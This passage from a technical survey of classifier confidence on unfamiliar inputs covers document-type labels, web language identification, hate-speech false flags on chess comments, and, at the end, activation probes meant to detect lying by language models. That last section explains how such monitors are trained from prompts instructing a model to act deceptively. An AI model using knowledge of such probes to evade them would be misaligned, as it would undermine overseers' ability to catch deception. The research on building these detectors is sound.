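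### What correcting the labels changed

About 10.5% of the labels in RVL-CDIP are wrong, according to a review in which seven student volunteers inspected all 400,000 pages. Roughly half of the mislabeled pages, 5.2% of the collection, belong to none of the 16 document types. Classifiers trained on the original data therefore learned to assign a type to some pages that fit none.

One such page is a placeholder that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" and is usually labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 placeholders in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 with other labels.

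The researchers corrected the labels where possible, removed pages without a clear single type, and retrained the models. The next table gives averages over three training runs, so its starting AUROCs differ slightly from those in the first table.

| Model | Accuracy on N, original labels | Accuracy on N, corrected labels | AUROC, N against O, original labels | AUROC, N against O, corrected labels |
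|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.6% | 78.1% | 0.641 | 0.718 |
| VGG-16 | 66.8% | 79.6% | 0.671 | 0.763 |
| BERT | 86.6% | 91.7% | 0.814 | 0.872 |
| RoBERTa | 88.8% | 92.5% | 0.822 | 0.894 |
| LayoutLM | 91.0% | 96.7% | 0.821 | 0.912 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 83.7% | 97.2% | 0.832 | 0.924 |

The seven retrained image models gained 0.08 to 0.10 in AUROC but still reached only 0.70 to 0.79. They improved because better labels made them better at recognising newer documents of the known types (N), so their confidence usually rose more on N than on off-axis documents (O). In a comparison of nine pairs of models, average confidence rose on both sets after the label correction. For ResNet-50, it rose from 0.902 to 0.932 on N and from 0.858 to 0.876 on O.

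The change in false acceptance at 95% retention varied widely between models. With the energy score, LayoutLMv3's rate fell from 74% of O to 48%, the lowest among the corrected models, while LayoutLM's rose from 59.5% to 68.9%. ResNet-50's rate with softmax confidence barely changed, from 92.5% to 91.9%. These figures come from single training runs, so the result for any one trained model is uncertain. LayoutLM's AUROC, for example, fell in the single-run comparison but rose when averaged over three runs.

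The review identified about 20,000 pages of no known type, which Larson and Leach left out of the corrected data. A developer could instead use them as background examples for a seventeenth class. That might help with other old tobacco files, but the results of Palechor and colleagues suggest it would help less with newer documents.

### Confidence about one attribute that depends on another

In RVL-CDIP, the identification codes correlate with document type even though they are irrelevant to it. For example, about 99.9% of the codes on handwritten pages begin with the digit 5. In *Multi-Attribute Open Set Recognition*, Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues (2022) deliberately created such correlations to see how they affect confidence.

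In one study, networks learned to name two attributes of an image, such as the shape and colour of a digit, and to give a separate confidence for each. Some test images had a shape or colour missing from the training data. Ideally, confidence about the shape falls when the shape is unfamiliar and stays the same when only the colour is unfamiliar.

The training sets differed in which combinations of shape and colour they contained. The table shows how well softmax confidence about each attribute separated familiar values of that attribute from unfamiliar ones.

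| Combinations in training | AUROC for shape | AUROC for colour |
|---|---|---|
| Every shape in every colour | 0.789 | 0.850 |
| Some combinations | 0.574 | 0.818 |
| Each shape in a single colour | 0.486 | 0.744 |

When each shape had its own colour during training, average confidence about the shape was the same for familiar and unfamiliar shapes, and fell only when the colour was unfamiliar. Either attribute was enough to predict both labels, and colour is easier to learn.

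The two confidences came from the same internal features, but the result was similar with a completely separate network for each attribute. The AUROC for shape still fell from 0.833 to 0.485, which suggests that the correlation in the training data caused the problem, rather than the shared features.

Saranrittichai and colleagues found the same effect in photographs of shoes, where they had not created the correlation. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 for recognising unfamiliar types of shoe but only 0.45 for unfamiliar materials. Confidence about the material fell when the type of shoe was unfamiliar but hardly changed when the material was unfamiliar.

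A sentiment classifier could have the same fault. If most favourable reviews in its training data were long and most unfavourable ones short, its confidence might depend largely on length. It could then label a long bus timetable favourable but abstain on a clearly favourable review of medium length.

### Choosing the on-axis comparison set

A test of abstention needs on-axis inputs that look like those the classifier will receive in use. If the on-axis inputs come from the original test set and the off-axis inputs come from elsewhere, the AUROC may mostly measure the difference between the two sources. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concludes that many existing detectors rely on such differences, so they can reject inputs from known classes that merely look different. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, therefore includes altered pictures of known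 classes, such as blurry photographs of dogs, among the on-axis inputs.

The off-axis inputs also need to match the stream. Larson and Leach took N and O from the same two sources, but in different proportions. In the 2022 version, most of N came from DocumentCloud and most of O from web searches, which returned fewer scans. Larson and colleagues' estimates for each source imply that about 69% of N and 83% of O had never been on paper, so the two sets still differed somewhat in appearance. The published images in O were also in colour, while those in N were grey. The later study converted all the images to grey because colour alone would otherwise have identified the off-axis documents.

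Even N is probably easier than a real stream of documents. N contains only clear examples of each type, whereas an office also receives forms that resemble questionnaires and memos that resemble letters. Classifiers tend to give such documents low confidence, so keeping 95% of them would require a lower threshold, which would let in more off-axis documents.

The comparison set also has to be large enough to set the threshold reliably. The 95% threshold depends on the 50 lowest-scoring documents in a set of 1,002, but on only five in a set of 100. If 1% of a stream is on-axis, an operator would need to read about 100,000 randomly chosen documents to find 1,000 suitable ones. Searching for them takes much less work, but tends to find clear examples that a classifier already handles well.

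## Language identifiers run over the whole web

Developers of translation systems and language models collect much of their text from the web. Most web pages have no language label, so a program called a language identifier assigns one. *What Language is This?* (2026) describes the usual design, a softmax classifier whose classes are a fixed list of languages. Pages of garbled code and pages in unlisted languages are both off-axis for such a program, but it still assigns them a language from the list.

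Someone who wants text in a rare language has to run the identifier over text that is almost all in other languages. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) tried this at Google in *Language ID in the Wild*. They trained identifiers for up to 1,629 languages and tested them on held-out text. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of a language's texts that get its label. The median F1 across the 1,629 languages was 97.9%.

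The researchers then ran a 224-language version, which had a median F1 of 96.8%, on about 100 billion web documents. They kept a sentence only if its label matched the most common label in its document. Speakers of 17 languages, most of which are rare online, checked samples of the collected text and found that typically only about 5% of the sentences were in the right language.

### Precision when the target is rare

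Let x be the share of pages in the target language, r the recall and f the false-flag rate. Out of N pages, the screen correctly collects xrN and wrongly collects (1 − x)fN, so:

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

Caswell and colleagues give an example with 100 billion pages, a recall of 99% and a false-flag rate of 0.01%. Their main text assumes 10,000 pages in the target language. The appendix has 100,000 in one line of the calculation but 10,000 in the next, and the published precision of about 0.1% follows from 10,000. The table shows both page counts and two languages that are more common.

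| Pages in the target language | Correctly collected | Wrongly collected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 10 million | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 10 million | 1% |
| 10 million | 9.9 million | 10 million | 50% |
| 1 billion | 990 million | 9.9 million | 99% |

The number of wrong pages hardly changes, because nearly the whole web is outside the target language in every row.

The same classifier looks excellent on a balanced test. Given 1,000 sentences in each of 101 languages, it would correctly label 990 of the target sentences and wrongly flag 10 of the other 100,000, a precision of 99%. To reach even 50% precision on the web, where there are 10,000 target pages, it would need a false-flag rate of about one in ten million. A developer could hardly measure such a low rate, since a test on a million unrelated pages would probably show no errors.

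The false-flag rate also depends on which languages the other pages are in. In *GlotLID*, Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) tested an identifier for more than 1,600 languages on equal amounts of text in each language. About 91% of the sentences it labelled Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, were right, and the 103 wrong ones were Tibetan. They then repeated the Tibetan part of the test 100 times to imitate a common language. This raised the number of Tibetan sentences labelled Dzongkha to 10,300, so only 9% of the sentences with that label were right.

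### Text that passes for a rare language

Caswell and colleagues used simple pattern searches to estimate how much of the text under each label was a particular kind of oddity. The table lists some of the worst cases.

| Kind of text | Label | Share of the text under that label |
|---|---|---|
| HTML code | Dimli | 93.1% |
| Misrendered PDF files | Varhadi | 90.8% |
| Words with a space after every letter | Lambadi | 72.1% |
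| Text containing the word "essay" | Oromo | 64.4% |
| Short sequences repeated many times | Bodo | 50.9% |
| Text containing web addresses | Fula | 44.5% |

These shares are approximate, and they would include a genuine Fula sentence that contained a web address. HTML code and misrendered files are off-axis because they aren't in any human language. But most of the spaced-out "Lambadi" was Telugu and the "essay" sentences were English. The identifier covered both languages, so these were ordinary mistakes about on-axis text.

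The identifier represents a text mainly by counting short sequences of letters, which helps explain the mistakes. A misrendered PDF consistently replaces letters with the wrong ones, so odd pairs such as "îë" recur throughout the text. These pairs probably lower the scores of languages with plenty of clean training text more than the score of some rare language, which then gets the label. Files with the same fault contain the same pairs, so they get the same label.

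In an ordinary sentence, letter sequences typical of the right language outweigh a few that are more typical of another. A line like "MEEEEEEE" consists almost entirely of one sequence, so nothing offsets even a weak association between that sequence and the wrong language. One such line was labelled Pular. The Oromo errors have a similar cause. "Essa" is one of the five most common four-letter sequences in Oromo, and half of the sentences labelled Oromo contained "essay" at least three times. Putting a space after every letter instead removes the longer sequences that would have identified the text as Russian or Telugu.

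Creative spelling can mislead an identifier even when a language has its own script. Some Cherokee letters look like Latin ones, and people use them to decorate English text. Cherokee script was a perfect sign of Cherokee in the training data, but only 16% of the web text labeled Cherokee was in that language.

A language that the identifier doesn't support tends to get the label of a supported relative, because the two share words and letter sequences. Caswell and colleagues found that most of the "Uyghur" they collected was Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script, which the identifier supported only in Cyrillic. They give no exact share because such errors are hard to count automatically. In *OpenLID-v3*, Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case, in which an identifier labelled 31% of the samples in an Occitan test set as Ligurian. Four of the seven translations in the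 set were in Francoprovençal, a related language that the identifier didn't support.

### Word lists and a stronger model

Caswell and colleagues tried two kinds of word list as a second check. The first removes a sentence if fewer than 20% of its words appear in a list of known words, typically about 15,000 per language. This filters out code and English essays but not text in a closely related language with a similar vocabulary. The second keeps a sentence only if it contains at least one word that is common in the target language and rare on the rest of the web, such as "wetin", which is common in Nigerian Pidgin but does not occur in English.

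They also trained a transformer, a more powerful kind of network, to identify languages. Its training included an extra task on the noisy text that the first identifier had collected. The table shows each method's precision for six of the languages and the median across all 17.

| Language | No filter | Share of known words | Distinctive word | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 2% | 86% | 76% | 95% |
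| Bhojpuri | 4% | 3% | 4% | 83% |
| Cherokee | 16% | 95% | 97% | 47% |
| Oromo | 5% | 78% | 80% | 33% |
| Swiss German | 2% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Median of all 17 | 6% | 59% | 49% | 60% |

According to the paper's summary, the transformer raised median precision from 5.5% to 71.2%, while the word lists reached 52.5% and 47.5%. Those medians match the per-language results only if Cherokee is excluded. With Cherokee included, as in the last row, the transformer is barely ahead of the simpler word list.

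The transformer was much better than the word lists at telling Bhojpuri from Hindi, but it could not discard English written in Cherokee letters, which a list of Cherokee words easily filters out. The researchers applied both methods in turn to build their final collection, although they only measured the precision of each separately.

On clean test sentences, the transformer's false-flag rate was 44% lower than the original identifier's. In the example with 10,000 target pages, that reduction would raise precision only from 0.1% to just under 0.2%. The gain on web text was far larger, probably because the transformer rejected many kinds of noise that a clean test doesn't contain.

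### One threshold for all languages, or one for each

GlotLID, the identifier from Kargaran and colleagues, can also abstain, returning "undetermined" if no language reaches a chosen probability. On a set of translated articles, a threshold of 0.5 cut the average false-flag rate from 0.42% to 0.13% and lowered average F1 from 0.917 to 0.887. That trade-off is good for most purposes, but a threefold cut in false flags only triples the odds that a collected page is in the right language. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would still be poor at about 3 to 1,000.

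In the same study, CLD3, an older Google identifier for about 100 languages, had an average F1 of 0.92 on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when the test contained only languages it supported. Its F1 fell to 0.54 when the test also included unsupported languages. Abstaining below a threshold of 0.7 raised F1 only to 0.62, recovering about a fifth of the loss.

Confidence is more useful for text that resembles nothing in the training data. GlotLID was not trained on Cherokee script, and it gave almost equal probability to several languages with other scripts. Without a threshold, it labelled 81 Cherokee sentences as Mandarin, but a threshold of 0.5 should reject them.

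A single threshold also treats languages unequally, because identifiers are usually less confident about a language with close relatives. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, therefore set a separate one for each language when they used GlotLID to build a collection of training text in over 1,000 languages. They first trained small language models in nine languages on text selected at different thresholds and compared the models' test results. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8, and Swahili with one around 0.3. The researchers then chose a formula that fitted most of the nine:

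threshold = median confidence − one standard deviation, but at least 0.3 and at most 0.9

A language with a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10 gets a threshold of 0.85. With a median of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.35, the formula gives 0.25, which the lower limit raises to 0.3.

This adjusts for how confident the identifier usually is about a label, but not for how rare the language is. The median also includes documents that were given the label wrongly. If 90% of the "Varhadi" documents are misrendered PDFs, the median mostly reflects the identifier's confidence on those PDFs, and the threshold may keep most of them.

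Penedo and colleagues therefore added a word-list filter for rare languages. For roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained none of the language's distinctive words. The filter removed those documents unless the web address contained a sign of the language, such as its name or code. Speakers audited three of the rarer languages and found that precision had improved by almost 30% in some cases.

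### What the filters discard

Even the low threshold for Swahili removed almost 65% of the documents with that label. Some of these were not in Swahili, so the figure overstates the loss of Swahili text by an unknown amount. A widely used language can still have plenty of pages after a loss that large, but a language with only 10,000 pages would be left with 3,500.

The filters are also likely to favour writing that resembles the identifier's training data, because identifiers tend to be most confident about such text. For many rare languages, that data comes mainly from Bible translations. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in the final FineWeb2 collection, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to both the shortage of other text online and the identifier's narrow training data. A language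 model trained on such a collection may learn the style of scripture but little about how people write to each other.

Fedorova and colleagues' language identifier has a "not a language" class. The genuine Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian sentences that most often ended up there were colloquial ones with missing punctuation, interjections and irregular grammar. The researchers also tried keeping a text only when two identifiers agreed on its language. For three regional languages of Italy, this cut the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.4% but removed 45% of the Venetian samples. On a collection of tweets by Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian users, the two identifiers never agreed, so the rule discarded everything.

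Even with such losses, the filtered text may not be cleaner. In the study by Caswell and colleagues, the filter based on known words rejected 57% of genuine test sentences in Chuvash, a language of Russia. Only 3% of the web text it kept was Chuvash, compared with 5% before filtering.

In Chow's terms, a rare language needs its own penalty for abstaining. The developer of a large multilingual model loses little by discarding a doubtful Chuvash page, but Chuvash speakers may lose one of the few informal texts from which a model could learn their language. Accepting every label can harm speakers too. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google Translate identified a sentence in Louisiana Creole as Bambara, a West African language, and produced nonsense. Louisiana Creole is not among the languages users can select by hand,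 so "undetermined" would have been a better answer for them.

### How well current tools reject noise

OpenLID-v3, the identifier that Fedorova and colleagues released in 2026, covers 194 languages. Its predecessor had no class for noise, and one large collection made with it had so much stray text under Ligurian, despite a confidence threshold of 0.5, that the researchers call the label a "trash bin". OpenLID-v3 adds a "not a language" class trained on random strings in various scripts and non-linguistic text from the web.

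The researchers also considered an "other" class for unsupported languages. They had text in about 1,900 of these, but for about 1,500 the only source was the Bible, in versions that the data's compilers considered unreliable. The researchers decided against the class and recommend adding the better-documented languages as separate classes.

With a threshold of 0.5, OpenLID-v3 had a false-flag rate of 0.25% on a test of web documents, compared with 0.39% for its predecessor. The test contained only text in known languages, so it measures confusion between languages, not how the model handles code or misrendered files. The new class should help with noise like its training examples. Palechor and colleagues' image experiments suggest it will help less with new kinds of noise, and a misrendered PDF is quite unlike a random string because it keeps some of the regularity of real words.

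The largest recent test shows the same gap. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers, mostly native speakers, label 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages. GlotLID's average F1 on the languages it supports was 96.5% on clean translated sentences but only 68.6% on these lines. An older identifier, CLD2, had the best result, 79.3%, but supports only 68 of the languages. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, came close to GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages in a pooled test (91.8% against 93.5%) but was far behind on African languages (66.6% against 90.6%).

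CommonLID is strong evidence that identifiers still have trouble with ordinary web writing. But it excludes noisy documents and short lines that contain only numbers, web addresses or emoji, and its samples come from text that existing identifiers had already assigned to a language. It therefore resembles Larson and Leach's set of newer documents of known types, but has no equivalent of their second set, which contains documents that fit no type.

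Neither study reports what share of garbled pages current tools reject. The trash-bin problem was serious enough in 2025 for the developers to redesign the classifier, and their tests do not show that the redesign solved it. A collector can check for the problem by having speakers read a random sample of the text under each label, as Caswell and colleagues did.

### Using the source of a text

Dent and colleagues argue that identifiers should use the source of a text as well as its letters, because worldwide language frequencies are a poor guide to rare languages. In their example, a text fits a rare language 100 times better than it fits English, but 40% of all text is in English and only one part in a million is in the rare language. English is then still 4,000 times more probable, so an identifier that used these frequencies would almost never find the rare language.

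Developers usually avoid this by giving rare languages extra weight in training. If the identifier treats the two languages as equally common, the rare one becomes 100 times more probable than English for the same text. The identifier can then find the rare language, but it also mislabels the millions of pages in the earlier calculation.

Dent and colleagues propose replacing the worldwide frequency with a local one, based on the website, the user's settings or earlier messages in a conversation. For example, Louisiana Creole is extremely rare on the web but common in online groups for people learning it. An identifier could rule out languages that are implausible in a given context, or lower their probability. FineWeb2's exception for web addresses that name the language is a simple version of this idea.

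Suppose half of the 10,000 pages in the earlier example are on websites connected with the language, and these sites have a million pages in total. If the identifier searches only those sites, with the same recall and false-flag rate, it collects 4,950 pages that are in the language and about 100 that are not. Precision rises from 0.1% to 98%, but the identifier misses the 5,000 pages on other sites.

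Dent and colleagues did not test their proposal, and the false-flag rate could be higher on such sites because related languages are probably more common there. Some of the most useful information, such as which community a writer belongs to, is also private. A local list of plausible languages still needs a "none of these" option, because a misrendered file on a Creole website is in neither Creole nor Bambara.

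## Hate-speech classifiers run over chess comments

On 28 June 2020, YouTube cut off a live chess broadcast in which Antonio Radić, who runs the channel Agadmator, was talking to the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. YouTube cited "harmful and dangerous" content. Accounts differ on whether it blocked the whole channel or only the video, but it reversed the decision within 24 hours. Radić guessed that the phrase "black against white" had set off a hate-speech filter. YouTube did not confirm this and said only that the removal was a mistake, according to Wired's *Why a YouTube Chat About Chess Got Flagged for Hate Speech* (2021).

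The incident led Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) to check whether hate-speech classifiers make this kind of error. For *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, they collected 681,995 comments on 8,818 videos from five chess channels and ran two classifiers over them. One was trained on tweets and the other on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Neither classifier was YouTube's, and the study tested comments rather than broadcasts, so the results can't explain what happened to Radić.

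The researchers then read a random sample of 100 comments flagged by each classifier. The last two rows of the table extrapolate the sample results to all the comments.

| | Trained on tweets | Trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments flagged | 1.25% | 0.43% |
| Number of flags | about 8,500 | about 2,900 |
| False flags in the sample of 100 | 87 | 82 |
| Correct flags in the sample | 5 | 15 |
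| Unclear cases in the sample | 8 | 3 |
| Estimated false flags in total | about 7,400 | about 2,400 |
| False flags per 1,000 comments | 10.9 | 3.5 |

### Over 80% wrong and about 1% wrong

The tweet classifier flagged 8,500 of the 681,995 comments, 7,400 of them wrongly. These errors made up about 87% of the flagged comments and about 1.1% of all comments. The share of wrong flags was so high because hateful comments were rare, as pages in rare languages are on the web.

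The Independent's *AI mistakes 'black and white' chess chat for racism* correctly reports that 82% of a sample of 1,000 flagged comments were false flags. Some other reports confused this figure with the share of all chess comments that were misclassified. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *YouTube AI Wrongly Flags Chess Content as Hate Speech, Blocks Popular Channel* (2021), says that over 80% of chess-related comments could be misclassified. That would be about 546,000 comments, more than 70 times the actual estimate.

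Which figure matters more depends on what happens to a flagged comment. If a platform deleted every comment the tweet classifier flagged, it would delete about 17 harmless ones for each hateful one. If moderators read the flagged comments first, they would read 8,500 instead of 681,995 and find roughly 430 hateful ones.

### Counting confident misclassifications

To count confident misclassifications, an operator fixes a threshold, runs the classifier on text from the new source, and labels a random sample of the flags. The operator then multiplies the share of false flags in the sample by the total number of flags to estimate the number of errors, and divides that estimate by the number of inputs to get the errors per input.

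The operator should fix the threshold before looking at any errors, because a value chosen afterward may suit that sample but do worse on the next batch. Wired tried some of the chess comments on classifiers from Facebook and Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. A comment that began "White's attack on black is brutal" scored just over 60% for hate speech, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it but one of 0.9 would not. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh reported labels without scores, so their figures include any false flags that a stricter threshold would have removed.

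A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. With 87 false flags in the sample, the 95% interval for the true share is 79% to 92%. The total number of flags is known exactly, so the tweet classifier made between about 6,700 and 7,900 false flags, or 9.9 to 11.5 per 1,000 comments.

For the Stormfront classifier, the interval for the share of false flags is 73% to 88%. This overlaps so much with the tweet classifier's interval that the samples can't show which classifier had the larger share. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh describe the Stormfront classifier as slightly better on this measure, but the difference is only five comments. The classifiers differ much more clearly in volume, since the tweet classifier flagged almost three times as many comments. Both seem to have found similar numbers of hateful comments, about 430 and 440, so the extra flags may have been of little benefit.

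The researchers also labelled 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged. Of these, 82.4% were false flags, 11.9% were correct and 5.7% were unclear. The larger sample narrows the interval for the false-flag rate to about 80% to 85%, but this rate combines both classifiers. The tweet classifier probably flagged most of the sampled comments, since it flagged more overall.

Unclear comments need a separate scoring rule. If the eight in the tweet classifier's sample count as errors, its error total rises from 7,400 to 8,100, more than the sampling interval allows for. Unclear cases are common in moderation. *GLiGuard* (2026) examined a safety classifier's apparent errors on five benchmarks and attributed a meaningful share of them to ambiguous or disputable labels.

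### When a test finds no false flags

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on posts from the social network Bluesky. One test set was 1,000 posts that human reviewers had judged safe, all by verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Four general-purpose models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, flagged none of these posts when the prompt contained a detailed moderation policy.

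A classifier that raises no false flags in a test may still have a true false-flag rate above zero. If the rate is r, the chance of seeing no false flags in n independent harmless inputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the result is compatible with any rate up to about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect.

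If a classifier flags none of 1,000 harmless posts, the upper limit on its false-flag rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a stream as large as the chess collection could produce about 2,000 false flags, not far below the Stormfront classifier's 2,400. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 harmless posts with no false flags.

The limit applies only to similar text and the same set-up. Official university posts are probably easier to classify than fans' arguments about a chess game. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 examples of past decisions instead of the written policy, it flagged 0.93% of the safe posts.

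### Missed cases

Labelling only the comments a classifier flagged can't show how many hateful ones it missed. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that every post flagged by the network's own moderation system was unsafe, but the system had flagged only 12% of the unsafe posts. Its 100% precision is also weak evidence that its flags are reliable, because it flagged six posts at most. A system whose flags were wrong 39% of the time would still get six in a row right about one time in 20.

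To estimate how many hateful comments the classifier missed, someone has to label comments that it passed. The tweet classifier passed about 673,000 chess comments. If one in 1,000 of these were hateful, it would have missed about 670, more than it found. A random sample of 1,000 passed comments would then contain one hateful comment on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

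*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate-speech classifiers on a random sample of tweets. Its 36 annotators labelled 240,000 tweets from a single day and found that about 0.7% were hateful. The study measured *average precision*, which summarises precision across different levels of recall, so both missed cases and false flags lower it. Across the models tested, average precision was 9.4% on the random tweets, 40% on existing academic datasets and 87% on sentences written to test specific abilities. A developer who relied on either of the usual tests would have expected far better results on ordinary tweets.

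### Words that mean something else in chess

Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suggest that words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" may have triggered the false flags. The writer of one flagged comment praised "one of the most beautiful attacking sequences" they had ever seen and credited the channel with getting them back into chess after 15 years.

The training data make the explanation plausible. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) describes the tweet classifier's data. Researchers selected only tweets that contained a term from a hate-speech lexicon and had people label 24,802 of them. Even the harmless examples therefore contained such a term, and few are likely to have been about chess. The second classifier's data came from *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018), which reports a similar error on the forum's own text,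 where a classifier flagged a headline about "black-on-white crime" that people had labelled as not hateful.

Suppose 5% of the training texts are hateful, and "black", "white" and "attack" are each five times as common in hateful texts as in the others. If the classifier treats the words as independent evidence, finding all three in a text multiplies the odds that it is hateful by 125, from 1:19 to 125:19, which is a probability of 87%. In chess comments, harmless writers use these words constantly, so the words should leave the odds almost unchanged, but the classifier cannot learn this from its training data.

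A word-association test in the chess study supports the idea that "black" and "white" have a different meaning in chess comments. The researchers trained a program to learn word associations from which words appear near each other, then used it to complete "black is to slave as white is to". The result was "slavemaster" after training on comments from Fox News or CNN videos, but "slave" after training on the chess comments, presumably because chess players write about both colours in the same way.

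The words alone can't account for all the flags. Almost 99% of the chess comments passed the tweet classifier, and many of those must have mentioned black or white. In Wired's informal test, a comment about a king's move scored 90% for "not hate speech", although it contained "white", "black" and "attack". The comment that scored above 60% for hate speech described one side "stomping" on the other's defences, so its violent tone may have raised its score. Replacing the colours with red and blue and counting how many flags disappear would test the effect of the colour words directly, but the chess study did not do this.

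Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on five commercial moderation services in *Lost in Moderation*. They changed only the word for a social group in otherwise identical neutral sentences, and separately measured how much each word contributed to a score. The services often relied on group words such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one test set with 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, Google's service labelled 385 of the 400 as toxic, so it falsely flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. The tests date from 2024, and the services may have changed since.

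Newer language models also react to trigger words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several safety classifiers on harmless requests containing words typical of prompt injection, an attack that tries to override an AI system's instructions. The Granite classifier flagged 1.8% of requests with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 4's rate rose from 0% to 2.7%, but this could be chance, since the percentages imply only 113 requests in each group, and zero false flags in 113 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7%.

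Removing the effect of offensive words would still leave many errors. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that all eleven language models it compared flagged harmless comments more often if they contained offensive terms. But about half of GPT-4o's false flags were on comments without such terms, which had a lower error rate but were more than five times as numerous. Models also seem to flag some short comments by inferring a hostile context that isn't in the text. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged "Yes you are." as toxic.

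The mix of test sentences can also make a classifier look biased against a group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of these 13 errors about Black people were on sentences using slurs that members of the group use among themselves, which the test included for only some groups. When the researchers compared the same sentences across groups, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval of 0.2 to 7.8. The flag rate on chess comments likewise depends on how many describe violent attacks and how many just thank the host.

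### Recent tests outside the training domain

Llama Guard 4 is designed to check conversations with AI assistants, so social media posts are outside its domain. In tests by Majumdar and colleagues, it flagged 15.3% of the safe Bluesky posts when it used its own list of harms, and 4.5% when the prompt included Bluesky's policy. Llama 4, the general model it is based on, flagged 2.0% with the same policy. The specialised safety training seems to have made the model worse at judging this kind of text.

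Llama Guard 4 flagged 11.5% of the random Bluesky posts, and 9% of those flags were correct. The tweet classifier from the chess study had a lower precision, about 5%, but Llama Guard 4 made roughly 105 false flags per 1,000 posts, almost ten times the tweet classifier's rate on chess comments. The two streams are not equally difficult, and 2.7% of the Bluesky posts were actually unsafe, which makes a higher precision easier to reach.

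Medical questions also cause false flags. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that a small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, while Google's ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no harmless questions but let through 54% of the harmful ones.

Specialised classifiers sometimes raise fewer false alarms than general models. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), general-purpose models wrongly flagged an average of 33% of harmless texts, and all four specialised classifiers had lower rates. But those general models included small, older ones such as Mistral-7B, whereas the four general models that flagged no safe Bluesky posts were newer and had a detailed policy to follow. One model in the *Safety-Flag* benchmark had few false alarms but failed to flag a statement calling for disabled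 children to be kept out of public schools.

In 2026, an image-moderation system also wrongly flagged pictures of chessboards as harmful. Origo's *Ok nélkül letiltott 8 ezer felhasználót a népszerű csevegőprogram* (2026) reports that the chat service Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 users over about two months for posting these and other harmless images, such as spreadsheets and game textures. Discord's system compares uploads with databases of known harmful images. A person was supposed to check each match, but because of a software fault, the system banned the accounts immediately.

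## Lie detectors inside language models, applied to ordinary requests

A lie can use the same words as an honest statement, so some researchers look for signs of lying in a language model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it reads a request and writes a reply. They train a *probe*, a small classifier that scores the activations for lying. Most requests give the model no occasion to lie. A short story or a sorting program, for example, is neither an honest statement nor a lie, but the probe still scores it. The score should be low, because the operator only wants to find lies.

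### From activations to a score

At every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, with 5,376 entries in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. To build a lie detector, developers choose a layer, run labelled examples through the model and record that layer's lists. In the simplest design, the examples are pairs of true and false statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan".

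Another common design, described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), uses the same statement with two different instructions. The developer tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then supplies the same words as its reply in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the". The developer leaves out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement is true, only from how the instruction changes the activations.

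One simple way to fit a probe, which Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe, is to subtract one group's average activations from the other's. The result is a direction in the space of activations. The score of a new text x is its *projection* onto that direction, usually with a constant added:

direction w = average for lies − average for truths

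score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + constant

The score is a logit, and 1/(1 + exp(−score)) converts it into a probability. Most of the probes in this section instead use logistic regression, which fits the weights and the constant to best predict the labels, but the score is still a projection.

### Where unrelated inputs land

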